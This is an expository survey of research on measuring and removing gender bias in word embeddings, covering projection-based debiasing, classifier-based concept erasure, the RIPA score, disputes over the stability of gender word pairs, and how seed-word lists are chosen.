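In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested for gender information outside the removed direction. They examined Google's embedding before and after Bolukbasi and colleagues neutralised and equalised it. They also examined a GloVe embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each vector, which a user can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg set aside gender-specific words and labelled every remaining word by its projection on *he* minus *she* in the original embedding. They then tested how much of this labelling they could recover from the altered vectors.

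In the first test, they took the 500 words that had originally leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and used *k*-means, a standard algorithm, to sort their vectors into two clusters without seeing the labels. In the second, they took 5,000 words, trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 of them, and had it predict the labels of the other 4,000. In the third, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's original projection.

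| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, altered | GloVe, standard | GloVe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg also applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether two sets of words, such as career and family words, differ in their average cosines with two other sets, such as male and female names. The altered word2vec embedding still linked male names with careers and female names with family. The associations between gendered names and mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts, also remained statistically significant, though the science result only narrowly (*p*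 = 0.047). They used first names throughout because the altered embeddings handle words like *girl* and *brother* well.

The explanation is in the dot product of two words, which splits into two parts:

*w* · *v* = (*w* · *g*)(*v* · *g*) + *w*⊥ · *v*⊥.

Neutralising removes a word's component along the gender direction *g* and leaves the rest of its vector. If *nurse* and *receptionist* had a cosine of 0.5 and each had a component of 0.3 along *g*, their cosine after neutralising and rescaling would still be 0.45. *Nurse* is then no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which also leaned feminine before neutralising. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

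Some of this grouping is hard to call bias. The words that leaned furthest towards *she* included *petite*, *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and those furthest towards *he* included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. Words about sport would cluster together in an embedding without any gender stereotypes, and one of the stated aims in 2016 was to preserve associations within categories such as fashion or football. Gonen and Goldberg could accept this and still make their practical point. A program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to prefer words that men tend to use, even without *he* or *she*, and it could do this whether the words group together because of gender or because of topic.

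A second reservation is that the labels come from *he* minus *she* alone, whereas the 2016 method removes the first component of ten pairs. In the model with *r* = 0.5, the cosine between one of the ten differences and the combined direction is about 0.74, so removing the combined direction leaves 45% of the squared length of *he* minus *she*. The classifier might have predicted the labels partly from this remainder. Removing *he* minus *she* itself would test whether it did, and Ravfogel and colleagues published such a test in 2020.

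### A theorem about the listed pairs

A few months after Gonen and Goldberg called the removal superficial, Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, subtracting the projections is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, which seemed to contradict that criticism.

They define "unbiased" in terms of the table of word associations that an embedding summarises. This table, *M*, has a row for each word and a column for each neighbouring word. In GloVe, each entry is the logarithm of a count. In skip-gram, it is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, minus a constant. A word *w* is unbiased with respect to a list of word pairs (*x*, *y*), such as (*woman*, *man*), if its entries for *x* and *y* are equal for every pair. For example, *door* would be unbiased with respect to *male* and *female* if it were equally associated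 with both.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the embedding reproduces the table without error, so that each entry is exactly the dot product of one word's vector and the other's context vector, the second vector that a word has for its role as a neighbour. The second is that every context vector is the same multiple λ of the word's ordinary vector. Writing *x*′ and *y*′ for the context vectors of *x* and *y*, we get

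*M*(*w*, *x*) − *M*(*w*, *y*) = *w* · (*x*′ − *y*′) = λ *w* · (*x* − *y*).

Subtracting from *w* its projection onto the span of all the differences makes *w* perpendicular to each *x* − *y*. The right-hand side is then zero for every pair, so the two entries are equal.

This differs from the 2016 procedure in two ways. First, the proof requires removing the full span of the differences, normally ten dimensions for ten pairs, rather than only the first component. For example, the differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the first component (1, 0). Removing it from the word (0.3, 0.4) leaves (0, 0.4), which has a dot product of 0.2 with the first difference and −0.2 with the second. The word still favours one side of each pair, even though the two dot products average to zero.

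Second, the vectors must keep their original lengths. The entries of *M* are dot products of unscaled vectors. If the vector for *he* is longer than the vector for *she*, a word with equal dot products with both has unequal cosines, and vice versa. Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1, so their method equalises cosines instead of the entries of *M*.

Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. An embedding has far fewer numbers than the table it summarises, so it can't reproduce every entry. The outline Ethayarajh and colleagues give for the second assumption starts from pairs whose differences are all identical. If they were, the span would be a single line, and one pair would work as well as ten. The theorem is best read as describing an ideal case that real embeddings approach to an unknown degree.

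Even in the ideal case, the guarantee covers only the word pairs on the list. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a word can be unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* but biased with respect to *policeman* and *policewoman*, because the two differences need not be parallel. They suggest this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could cluster words by gender after debiasing.

More basically, the two results are compatible because they concern different entries in the table. The theorem equalises a neutral word's associations with *she* and *he*, and does the same for the other pairs, whereas the clusters depend on the neutral words' associations with one another. For example, a corpus could have *nurse* near *she* and *he* equally often, but still mostly near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *patient*, while *captain* appears near *boss* and *skipper*. This corpus could be completely unbiased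 by the theorem's definition, but an embedding trained on it would still place the formerly feminine occupations in one group and the formerly masculine ones in another.

### Removing more directions

Gender information can remain after one direction is removed, so in June 2026 Kresin and colleagues tried removing more. Removing the first component of the seed-pair differences took direct bias almost to zero, but the WEAT score fell slowly and irregularly as they removed more components, and sometimes rose. When they removed one component at a time and kept the others, no single component had a strong effect on WEAT. They conclude that the kind of association WEAT measures is spread over many dimensions.

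They also take the sharp drop in direct bias as support for the claim that gender bias occupies very few dimensions. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because the direct bias score measures projections on only one direction. The WEAT results are more informative because that test doesn't use the removed direction.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to find the directions to remove. They labelled words in a GloVe embedding as Gonen and Goldberg had done, taking the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. They trained a linear classifier to predict the labels, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. The method uses thousands of words, labelled using the direction *he* minus *she*, instead of a few seed pairs.

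Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the improvement came only from removing more directions by comparing ten learned directions with the differences of the ten 2016 pairs. A linear classifier still identified the labels with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the pair differences, but with only 54.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they removed the learned directions instead.

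The reservation about the labels doesn't apply to the 80.7% figure, because this test removed the whole span of the ten differences. That span includes *she* minus *he*, the direction that defined the labels, so the classifier could not use any remainder of it. Noise in the combined direction can't explain the result either, since the test did not rely on that direction alone. The embedding has other directions that are correlated with gender and lie outside the span of the pair differences.

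After all 35 rounds, linear accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and clusters no longer matched the labels. Links in the association tests with names were no longer significant. But a small neural network, which is not restricted to linear boundaries, still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

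Ravfogel and colleagues infer that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They repeated the experiment with a simpler direction, the mean vector of the feminine words minus the mean vector of the masculine words. One projection was enough for two classes, while Ravfogel and colleagues' method of repeated projection needed 10 to 15. With neutral words as a third class, the simpler method uses two projections, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34%, about chance.

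*LEACE* (2023) proves a general theorem that a linear classifier trained in the usual ways can do no better than one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, all classes have the same mean vector. A linear score is a constant plus a dot product, so its average over a class depends only on the class mean, and classes with equal means have equal average scores. Subtracting each word vector's projection on the difference between two class means makes those means equal. A linear classifier's own direction depends mainly on the words near the boundary between the classes, which is why repeatedly training a classifier and removing its direction takes so many rounds.

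The mean difference of seed pairs is also the difference between two class means, but the classes are the ten feminine and ten masculine seed words. Removing it makes the feminine and masculine means equal for these twenty words, but not necessarily for the thousands of other words. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting gender association, provided that the direction is computed from the words whose association one wants to hide.

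Haghighatkhah and colleagues also show that one benefit of the repeated method had nothing to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that the method raised the embedding's agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing only the single mean difference left the agreement at 0.373, while adding random projections produced the same kind of improvement as the repeated method.

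### Traces that a linear method cannot remove

Two groups of words can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose the feminine words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the masculine words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so linear classifiers fail. But multiplying a word's two coordinates gives 1 for every feminine word and −1 for every masculine one, and a nonlinear classifier can learn such a rule. In the experiment by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% after they removed the means.

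In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020), Vargas and Cotterell asked whether a curved version of the 2016 method would remove more bias. They kept the method's structure but replaced the dot product with other similarity functions, called kernels. This amounts to mapping the vectors into a larger space and finding the principal component of the seed pairs there, where a straight direction can correspond to a curved surface in the original space.

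The nonlinear kernels did not consistently improve on the linear method. In Google's embedding, the linear method reduced the accuracy of the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used from 97.4% to 70.2%, and the three kernels reduced it to between 71.5% and 72.0%. In GloVe, accuracy was 75.7% after the linear method, slightly better at 75.3% and 75.4% with two of the kernels, and 91.4% with the third. In Google's embedding, the association of career and family words with gender was nearly the same after either method, with an effect size of 1.62 originally, 1.33 after the linear method, and between 1.31 and 1.32 with the kernels.

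Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, though they note that a different nonlinear method might do better. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the kernels they tested extract no more from the ten pairs than a linear method does. It doesn't show that a linear subspace contains all the gender information, since the classifier still scored well above 50% after every version of the procedure. Their 70.2% is also far below the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg reported for a similar test on the same embedding. One known difference is that Vargas and Cotterell neutralised all words and skipped equalising, but this alone should not matter for words that both groups neutralised. The classifier's accuracy evidently depends on details of the procedure as well as on the embedding.

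Later methods remove nonlinear traces of gender, but they also lose other information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that gives feminine and masculine words the same distribution, not just the same mean. In 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, this reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 51.8%, but the projection kept only 125 dimensions, and agreement with human similarity judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The 2016 method removes only one dimension and hardly affects such scores.

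How much a method has to remove depends on how closely gender is tied to the other information in the vectors. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a nonlinear method can, in an ideal case, erase an attribute completely while preserving all other information. Their proof assumes that the other information is statistically independent of the attribute. They acknowledge that if the two are entangled, the content worth keeping can itself reveal the attribute, so no method can erase the attribute completely and preserve everything else. Words about sport and childcare are entangled with gender as long as writers mention men more often in connection with sport and women more often in connection with childcare.

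## Does it matter which pair is used? The dispute of 2019 and 2020

If every gender pair had the same difference vector, one pair would work as well as ten. In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a new bias score in the same paper as their theorem on removing bias, and wrote that replacing one gender pair with another would have "a negligible impact" on the score. The following year, Zhang and colleagues tested ten pairs one at a time and found that changing the pair often moved a profession from the masculine side to the feminine side or back.

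### RIPA and the log ratio

The new score is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It is the dot product of a word's vector with a unit vector *b*, the first principal component of the difference vectors of one or more seed pairs. With the ten pairs of 2016, *b* is the gender direction, and RIPA differs from the 2016 projection mainly because the word vectors keep their original lengths. With a single pair (*x*, *y*), it is

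RIPA(*w*) = *w* · (*x* − *y*) / ‖*x* − *y*‖.

Ethayarajh and colleagues find the single-pair version the easiest to interpret because, under the assumptions of their theorem, it has a simple link to the corpus. In that ideal case, where each context vector is λ times the word's ordinary vector, subtracting the association table's entry for *w* and *y* from its entry for *w* and *x* cancels the overall frequency of *w* and leaves the logarithm of a ratio:

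RIPA(*w*) = log [ P(*w* near *x*) / P(*w* near *y*) ] / ( λ ‖*x* − *y*‖ ).

Suppose *nurse* is twice as likely to occur near *woman* as near *man*. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so with λ = 1 and a difference vector of length 3.2, the score is 0.22. A word equally likely to occur near both has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.

The claim about pairs follows from this formula if *queen* minus *king* is the same vector as *woman* minus *man*. The ratio is then the same for both pairs whatever the word *w*, and so is the length. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the pairs must have "roughly the same difference vector". This is a strict condition for real text. If *nurse* is twice as likely near *woman* as near *man*, it must also be about twice as likely near *queen* as near *king*, and the two pairs' ratios must roughly match for every other word too. Phrases such as "beauty queen" would break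 the pattern, because they add contexts to *queen* that *king* lacks.

### The door and the curtain

Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast RIPA with WEAT, the association test that Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The test starts from the association of each target word, such as a science or art word, with two sets of attribute words *A* and *B*, such as male and female terms:

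*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*.

The effect size is the mean of *s* over the first target set minus its mean over the second, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the target words. The *p*-value comes from a permutation test. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes this test, which divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the groups exceeds the difference between the actual target sets.

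To show how easily a researcher could manipulate the test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used *door* and *curtain* as the two target sets and varied the gender words.

| Gender words | Difference in *s* | Effect size | *p* | WEAT's verdict on *door* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine* against *feminine* | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male than *curtain* |
| *girlish* against *boyish* | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
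| *woman* against *man* | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female than *curtain* |

The effect sizes and *p*-values are uninformative here. With two target words, the standard deviation of *s* is always half the difference between their values, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. *Dog* and *cat* get an effect size of 2.0 from *womanly* and *manly*, although their values of *s* differ by only 0.001. Two words can also be divided into groups in only two ways, so *p* can only be 0 or 0.5. The "inconclusive" verdict depends on the order of the gender words, since entering *boyish* first would have given an effect size of 2.0 and a *p* of 0. A test with eight words in each target set has 12,870 possible divisions, so its *p*-value is much more informative.

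Larger sets do not fix every problem with the effect size. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that the effect size can be zero even when individual words are strongly associated with one gender, because opposite associations can cancel within each set.

The reversal in the first column of numbers is real, but it is a poor argument for RIPA. For vectors of length 1, the difference in *s* equals

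(*door* − *curtain*) · (*x* − *y*).

RIPA divides the same dot product by the length of *x* − *y*, which is positive and so can't change the sign. With unit vectors, RIPA would also rank *door* as more masculine than *curtain* with one pair and more feminine with the other. Keeping the original lengths could change the result for particular words, but the formula doesn't prevent a reversal. Ethayarajh and colleagues could reply that their claim doesn't cover this case, because the difference vectors of *masculine*–*feminine* and *woman*–*man* are not the same. But WEAT with one word on each side would be just as stable if the condition held and the words had equal lengths.

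### Ten pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues used Google's word2vec embedding, with the ten word pairs and 320 of the professions from the 2016 paper. They examined four measures: the 2016 projection, the association *s* from WEAT, RIPA, and a neighbourhood measure based on the work of Gonen and Goldberg. With a single pair and unit vectors, the projection and the WEAT association both equal the word's cosine with *x* minus its cosine with *y*, so the four measures give three different scores. The neighbourhood measure finds a word's 100 nearest neighbours in a list of 26,145 gender-neutral words, subtracts the number that lean male from the number that lean female, and divides by 100.

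They treated each pair as an annotator that labels every profession male or female according to the sign of its score, and measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among any number of annotators. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, given how often the annotators use each label. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%. A kappa of 0.45 therefore means that two pairs agree, on average, on at least 72.5% of the professions.

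Agreement across the ten pairs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45 for the difference in cosines, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood measure. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same sign for all ten pairs with either of the first two measures, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbourhood measure. The RIPA score of *surgeon* was male with *she*–*he* and female with *woman*–*man*. Zhang and colleagues also replaced *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen*, the example Ethayarajh and colleagues had given. This changed the RIPA sign for 91 of the 320 professions (28%), which does not seem negligible.

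They scored 48,088 frequent words with each of the ten pairs and compared the changes with the standard deviation of all the scores. On average, changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in 69% of cases for the difference in cosines, 66% for RIPA and 71% for the neighbourhood measure.

The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between RIPA and the difference in cosines, the two formulas based on dot products. With the pair held fixed, the two formulas agreed on the signs of the professions with an average kappa of 0.83. They agreed much less with the neighbourhood measure, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.48, respectively.

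### Capital letters, plurals, animals and traits

Zhang and colleagues then compared each pair with its capitalised version, such as *She*–*He*, and 230 professions with their plural, capitalised and upper-case forms. They also tested whether the measures gave the known answer for 26 animal names, such as *hen* and *rooster*, and 58 words for personality traits. The traits came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable for men, such as "assertive", and for women, such as "compassionate". The table gives the average kappa over the ten pairs.

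| Comparison | Difference in cosines | RIPA | Neighbourhood measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and capitalised pair | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Profession and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession and its capitalised form | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession and its upper-case form | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Animal names and their actual sex | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Traits and their stereotyped gender | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

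Capitalising a pair sometimes changes its meaning, as with *Guy*, which is also a first name. *She*–*He* agreed fairly well with *she*–*he*, with a kappa of 0.80 for RIPA, but *Gal*–*Guy* had almost no agreement with *gal*–*guy*, at 0.04. Zhang and colleagues list *mary* and *john* in lower case as one of their standard pairs, whereas the 2016 paper uses *Mary* and *John*. Writers rarely use the lower-case forms as names, which may have reduced the average agreement.

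The results for plurals are more troubling, because a profession's stereotype should not depend on grammatical number. With *she*–*he*, the difference in cosines classed *surgeon* as male and *surgeons* as female. The neighbourhood measure changed least between singular and plural, probably because a word and its plural share many neighbours, but it was the worst of the three at identifying the sex of animals.

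Half of the 26 animal names are female and half male, so kappa can be converted into the number of names classified correctly. With the difference in cosines, *she*–*he* had a kappa of 0.54, which means it classified 20 names correctly. *Female*–*male* had a kappa of 0.08 and got 14 right, one more than expected from guessing. Part of the failure is due to the list, which counts *dog*, *lion*, *tiger* and *drone* as male and *duck* and *goose* as female. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that *lion* can refer to either sex, and in news text *drone* is more likely to mean an aircraft than a bee.

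On the traits, *mother*–*father* did best, with a kappa of about 0.45 on all three scores. *Woman*–*man* was close to zero, and *girl*–*boy* was slightly negative on two of the three. With *woman*–*man*, the neighbourhood measure classed "compassionate" as male but "compassionately" as female. A low kappa here could mean that the measure misses a stereotype present in the text, or that journalists don't use these words as a 1974 questionnaire would suggest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the traits may seldom appear close to words like *he* and *she*. Their test therefore shows that the scores are a poor guide to this set of stereotypes, but it can't show why.

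### Why scores near zero reverse

Zhang and colleagues point out that even the high average cosine of about 0.5 between the ten difference vectors does not guarantee equal signs. If two unit differences *d*₁ and *d*₂ have a cosine of 0.5, then

*d*₂ = 0.5 *d*₁ + 0.87 *u*,

where *u* is a unit vector at right angles to *d*₁. A word that scores *a* on *d*₁ and *b* on *u* therefore scores 0.5*a* + 0.87*b* on *d*₂. The sign reverses if *b* has the opposite sign to *a* and is more than 0.58 times as large.

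For a random unit vector in 300 dimensions, *b* has a standard deviation of about 0.058. If *b* varies this much among real words, the chance of a reversal depends on the first score as follows.

| Score on the first difference | Chance that the second has the opposite sign |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.1% |

Profession words probably vary more than this along *u*, because the pair-specific parts include associations, such as informality and family, that matter for words about people. Reversals would then occur further from zero than the table suggests, but they would still be most common near zero.

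The same geometry predicts the overall level of agreement. For words scattered evenly in all directions, the chance that two differences give a word opposite signs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a third of the signs should differ, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. The observed kappas, 0.45 and 0.42, are slightly higher. In the model of shared and pair-specific parts with *r* = 0.5, all ten pairs should give the same sign for 18% of words, and the observed figure was about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed on the signs of more professions. The reversals therefore mostly follow from the average cosine and are not separate evidence of unreliability.

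The large changes in the size of the scores have a similar explanation. In the model, the difference between a word's scores on two pairs has the same standard deviation as the scores themselves, so about 32% of changes should exceed one standard deviation. But the standard deviation used as the threshold came from the general vocabulary, and the scores of words with gender stereotypes vary more. In the June 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, scores on *he* minus *she* had a standard deviation of 0.14 for such words and 0.07 for background words. If the scores of professions also vary twice as much as those of other words, 62% of changes should exceed the threshold, close to the 66% and 69% that Zhang and colleagues observed.

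Agreement on signs understates how well the pairs agree on neutral words. Suppose a hundred professions have no gender association and all ten pairs give them scores within 0.01 of zero. Small random errors would determine the signs, so kappa would be about 0 even though every score was accurate. A fairer test would count scores close to zero as neutral, or check only the professions that at least one pair places far to one side. Zhang and colleagues report sign reversals and large changes separately, so their figures do not show how many professions moved from clearly masculine to clearly feminine.

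The sign test is fair, however, when a researcher treats the sign as a finding. Someone who uses only *she*–*he* to report that *surgeon* is male in an embedding is making a claim that *woman*–*man* contradicts. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) avoids relying on one pair by computing RIPA for all the feminine–masculine pairs in its WEAT lists and reporting the minimum, median and maximum over ten trained embeddings. Stability can also depend on the words being scored. In *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021), groups of words derived from the paper's own data passed the pair-stability test, but word lists from other research did not.

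### Does the condition hold?

The formula requires the pairs to have roughly the same difference vector, but for the ten pairs in Google's embedding, the typical angle between two differences is about 60 degrees. Although the formula is sound in the ideal case, the results of Zhang and colleagues show that it does not apply to real gender pairs.

That step uses "the analogy holds" in two senses. In the strict sense, defined in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018), adding the same vector to *man* and *king* must give exactly *woman* and *queen*. The usual analogy test is looser, and the paper's skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia solved 83.6% of its "family" questions, which include pairs such as *brother* and *sister*. Fournier and colleagues showed that success on this test depends more on how similar the two words in each pair are than on whether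 the pairs' differences are parallel. An embedding can therefore correctly give *queen* as the answer even if *queen* minus *king* is a poor substitute for *woman* minus *man*.

The 2018 paper also contains evidence on how much the differences vary in length. In the ideal case, the squared length depends on how often the two words of a pair occur near each other. The variance of this quantity was 2.90 among the family pairs, compared with 0.35 among common countries and their capitals. However, with the constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues use, a pair one standard deviation from the family average would have a difference only 8 or 9% longer or shorter than usual. The difference vector should therefore affect RIPA mainly through its direction, since variation in its length has little effect on RIPA and none on its sign.

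Even for a fixed pair, RIPA scores only loosely reflect the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the scores in their embedding with those predicted by the log ratio, averaging both over the ten 2016 pairs despite their claim that one pair would be enough. For 200 neutral words, the average absolute score was 0.119, close to the predicted 0.125. For 68 stereotyped words, it was 0.450, compared with a predicted 0.253. They conclude that skip-gram amplifies the gender associations of stereotyped words. *Nurse* had a predicted score of −0.19 but scored −1.05 in the embedding, where negative scores are feminine. *Architect*, with a predicted score near zero, changed sign, from −0.06 to 0.16.

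One assumption behind the log ratio is that context vectors are positive multiples of word vectors. Taken literally, this is clearly false for skip-gram. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that its context vectors point almost in the opposite direction from its word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless cite this work when they set λ to 1. The finding may matter less than it seems, because the formula uses only differences between context vectors. If the opposite direction came from a shift shared by all context vectors, the shift would cancel in the subtraction. GloVe doesn't have this problem because its word and context vectors are nearly identical.

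### From single pairs to the ten-pair direction

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is robust enough to remove bias reliably. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which tested single pairs, whereas the 2016 method removes a direction estimated from all ten pairs. Their results apply directly to the 2016 occupation ranking, which used only *she*–*he*, although they found neutral opposites like this one to be among the more robust pairs.

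Pairs are combined because single pairs disagree, and that disagreement does not show how stable the combination is. The model with *r* = 0.5 predicts how well two separate lists of pairs would agree if each list had its own independent errors.

| Pairs in each list | Cosine between the two directions | Words with opposite signs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 19% | 0.63 |
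| 10 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.80 |

Even with ten pairs in each list, about one word in seven would change sign, so the ten-pair direction is still unreliable for classifying words near zero. The real figure could be higher because the errors of the ten 2016 pairs are not fully independent.

Combining pairs would help less with traits than with animals. If the correct labels are treated as the signs of another normally distributed score, the model predicts that using ten pairs instead of one would raise kappa from 0.42 to about 0.62 for animals, but only from 0.17 to 0.23 for traits. Most of the failure on traits would remain because it comes from what the pairs have in common or from the list of traits, not from errors specific to each pair.

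Random variation in training is probably not the main reason pairs disagree. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen trained each embedding 32 times from different random starting points. Most pairs gave consistent scores across the 32 versions, with reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Retraining on the same text does not reveal errors that come from the text itself, such as those that arise when a word has a second meaning or occurs too rarely.

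The high values of Cronbach's alpha in the same study need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because alpha measures the reliability of the average over all the pairs, while Fleiss' kappa measures how well individual pairs agree. Du, Fang and Nguyen used 23 pairs, so an average correlation of only 0.09 between the pairs' scores would be enough for an alpha of 0.7.

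## Building and checking a list of pairs, 2021 to 2026

Combining several pairs reduces the errors specific to each one, but a researcher still has to choose the pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not explain how they chose their ten, and many later papers reused the same pairs. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, studied where such lists come from and how much they affect results.

### Where seed words come from

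Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. A seed set is a list of words that represents one concept, so a list of gender pairs consists of two seed sets, one feminine and one masculine. Seven of the papers extracted seed words from a corpus, seven reused words from earlier work on bias, six borrowed them from psychology and other social sciences, and five selected them by hand. Three adapted dictionaries and similar resources, two asked crowdworkers, and two used government statistics such as the US census. These counts add up to more than 18 because some papers used more than one source.

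Several of these lists would distort a measurement. One list of words for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so it would link housework to women in almost any text. Two lists of common surnames, one for Black and one for white Americans, have 19 of their 20 names in common. The shared names cancel when one list's mean is subtracted from the other's, so the "racial" direction is *howard* minus *nelson*.

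To test the lists, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on four corpora: *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 (7 million words), Wikipedia articles (99 million), Goodreads reviews of romance books (25 million), and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books (14 million). These corpora are much smaller than the 100 billion words used to train Google's embedding, but their size is typical of research on how a particular group of writers portrays women and men. Antoniak and Mimno drew 20 random samples of documents from each corpus and trained a 100-dimensional skip-gram embedding on each sample. The variation among the 20 embeddings shows how much a result depends on which documents are in the corpus.

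They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers write more negatively about women in one genre than in another. They averaged the vectors of unpleasant words such as *filth* and *murder*, and measured how similar six feminine seed sets were to this average. One set was the feminine half of the 2016 pairs, and another consisted of stereotyped occupations such as *nanny* and *receptionist*. All six sets gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the choice of set. This comparison is harsher than a test of gender directions because it doesn't subtract a masculine set. Anything the feminine words share with their masculine partners, such as an association with family, therefore affects the result.

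### Shuffling the pairs

The principal component also depends on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno computed the principal components of the ten 2016 pairs in the *New York Times* embeddings and found one dominant component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had in Google's embedding. They then shuffled the words so that most had the wrong partner. No single component dominated the shuffled pairs, although the share of variance explained still fell more steeply from one component to the next than it did for pairs of random words.

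The paper's appendix lists the shuffled pairs, and sorting them by type suggests why.

| Type of difference | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|
| Pronoun minus noun | *herself*–*man*, *her*–*guy*, *she*–*boy* |
| Noun minus pronoun | *woman*–*his*, *daughter*–*he*, *girl*–*himself* |
| Still correctly matched | *mother*–*father*, *female*–*male* |
| Other | *Mary*–*son*, *gal*–*John* |

Six of the ten differences now contrast a pronoun with a noun, three in each direction. These contrasts largely cancel in the average, but not in the principal component, which depends on their squares. Part of the squared length that used to lie along the gender direction now lies along a grammatical direction.

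Shuffling the pairs also changed the most extreme words on the first component. With the correct pairs, the words at one end were *herself*, *ms*, *her*, *she* and *pregnant*, and the words at the other end were *his*, *himself*, *syndergaard*, *baseball* and *pitching*. With another shuffled list, *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* all fell at the same end. That list includes *mother*–*his* and *daughter*–*himself*, which subtract a pronoun from a family word, and *woman*–*son* and *gal*–*father*, which subtract a family word from another noun. The component apparently picked up family, much as the mismatched pairs in the earlier invented example picked up age.

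Even the correctly matched pairs give a direction that depends on the corpus. The surname of Noah Syndergaard, a pitcher for the New York Mets, had a cosine of −0.38 with the direction, almost the same as *himself* at −0.39. Someone studying how the newspaper portrayed men that spring would want to capture the association with baseball, but it isn't part of the definition of *he*.

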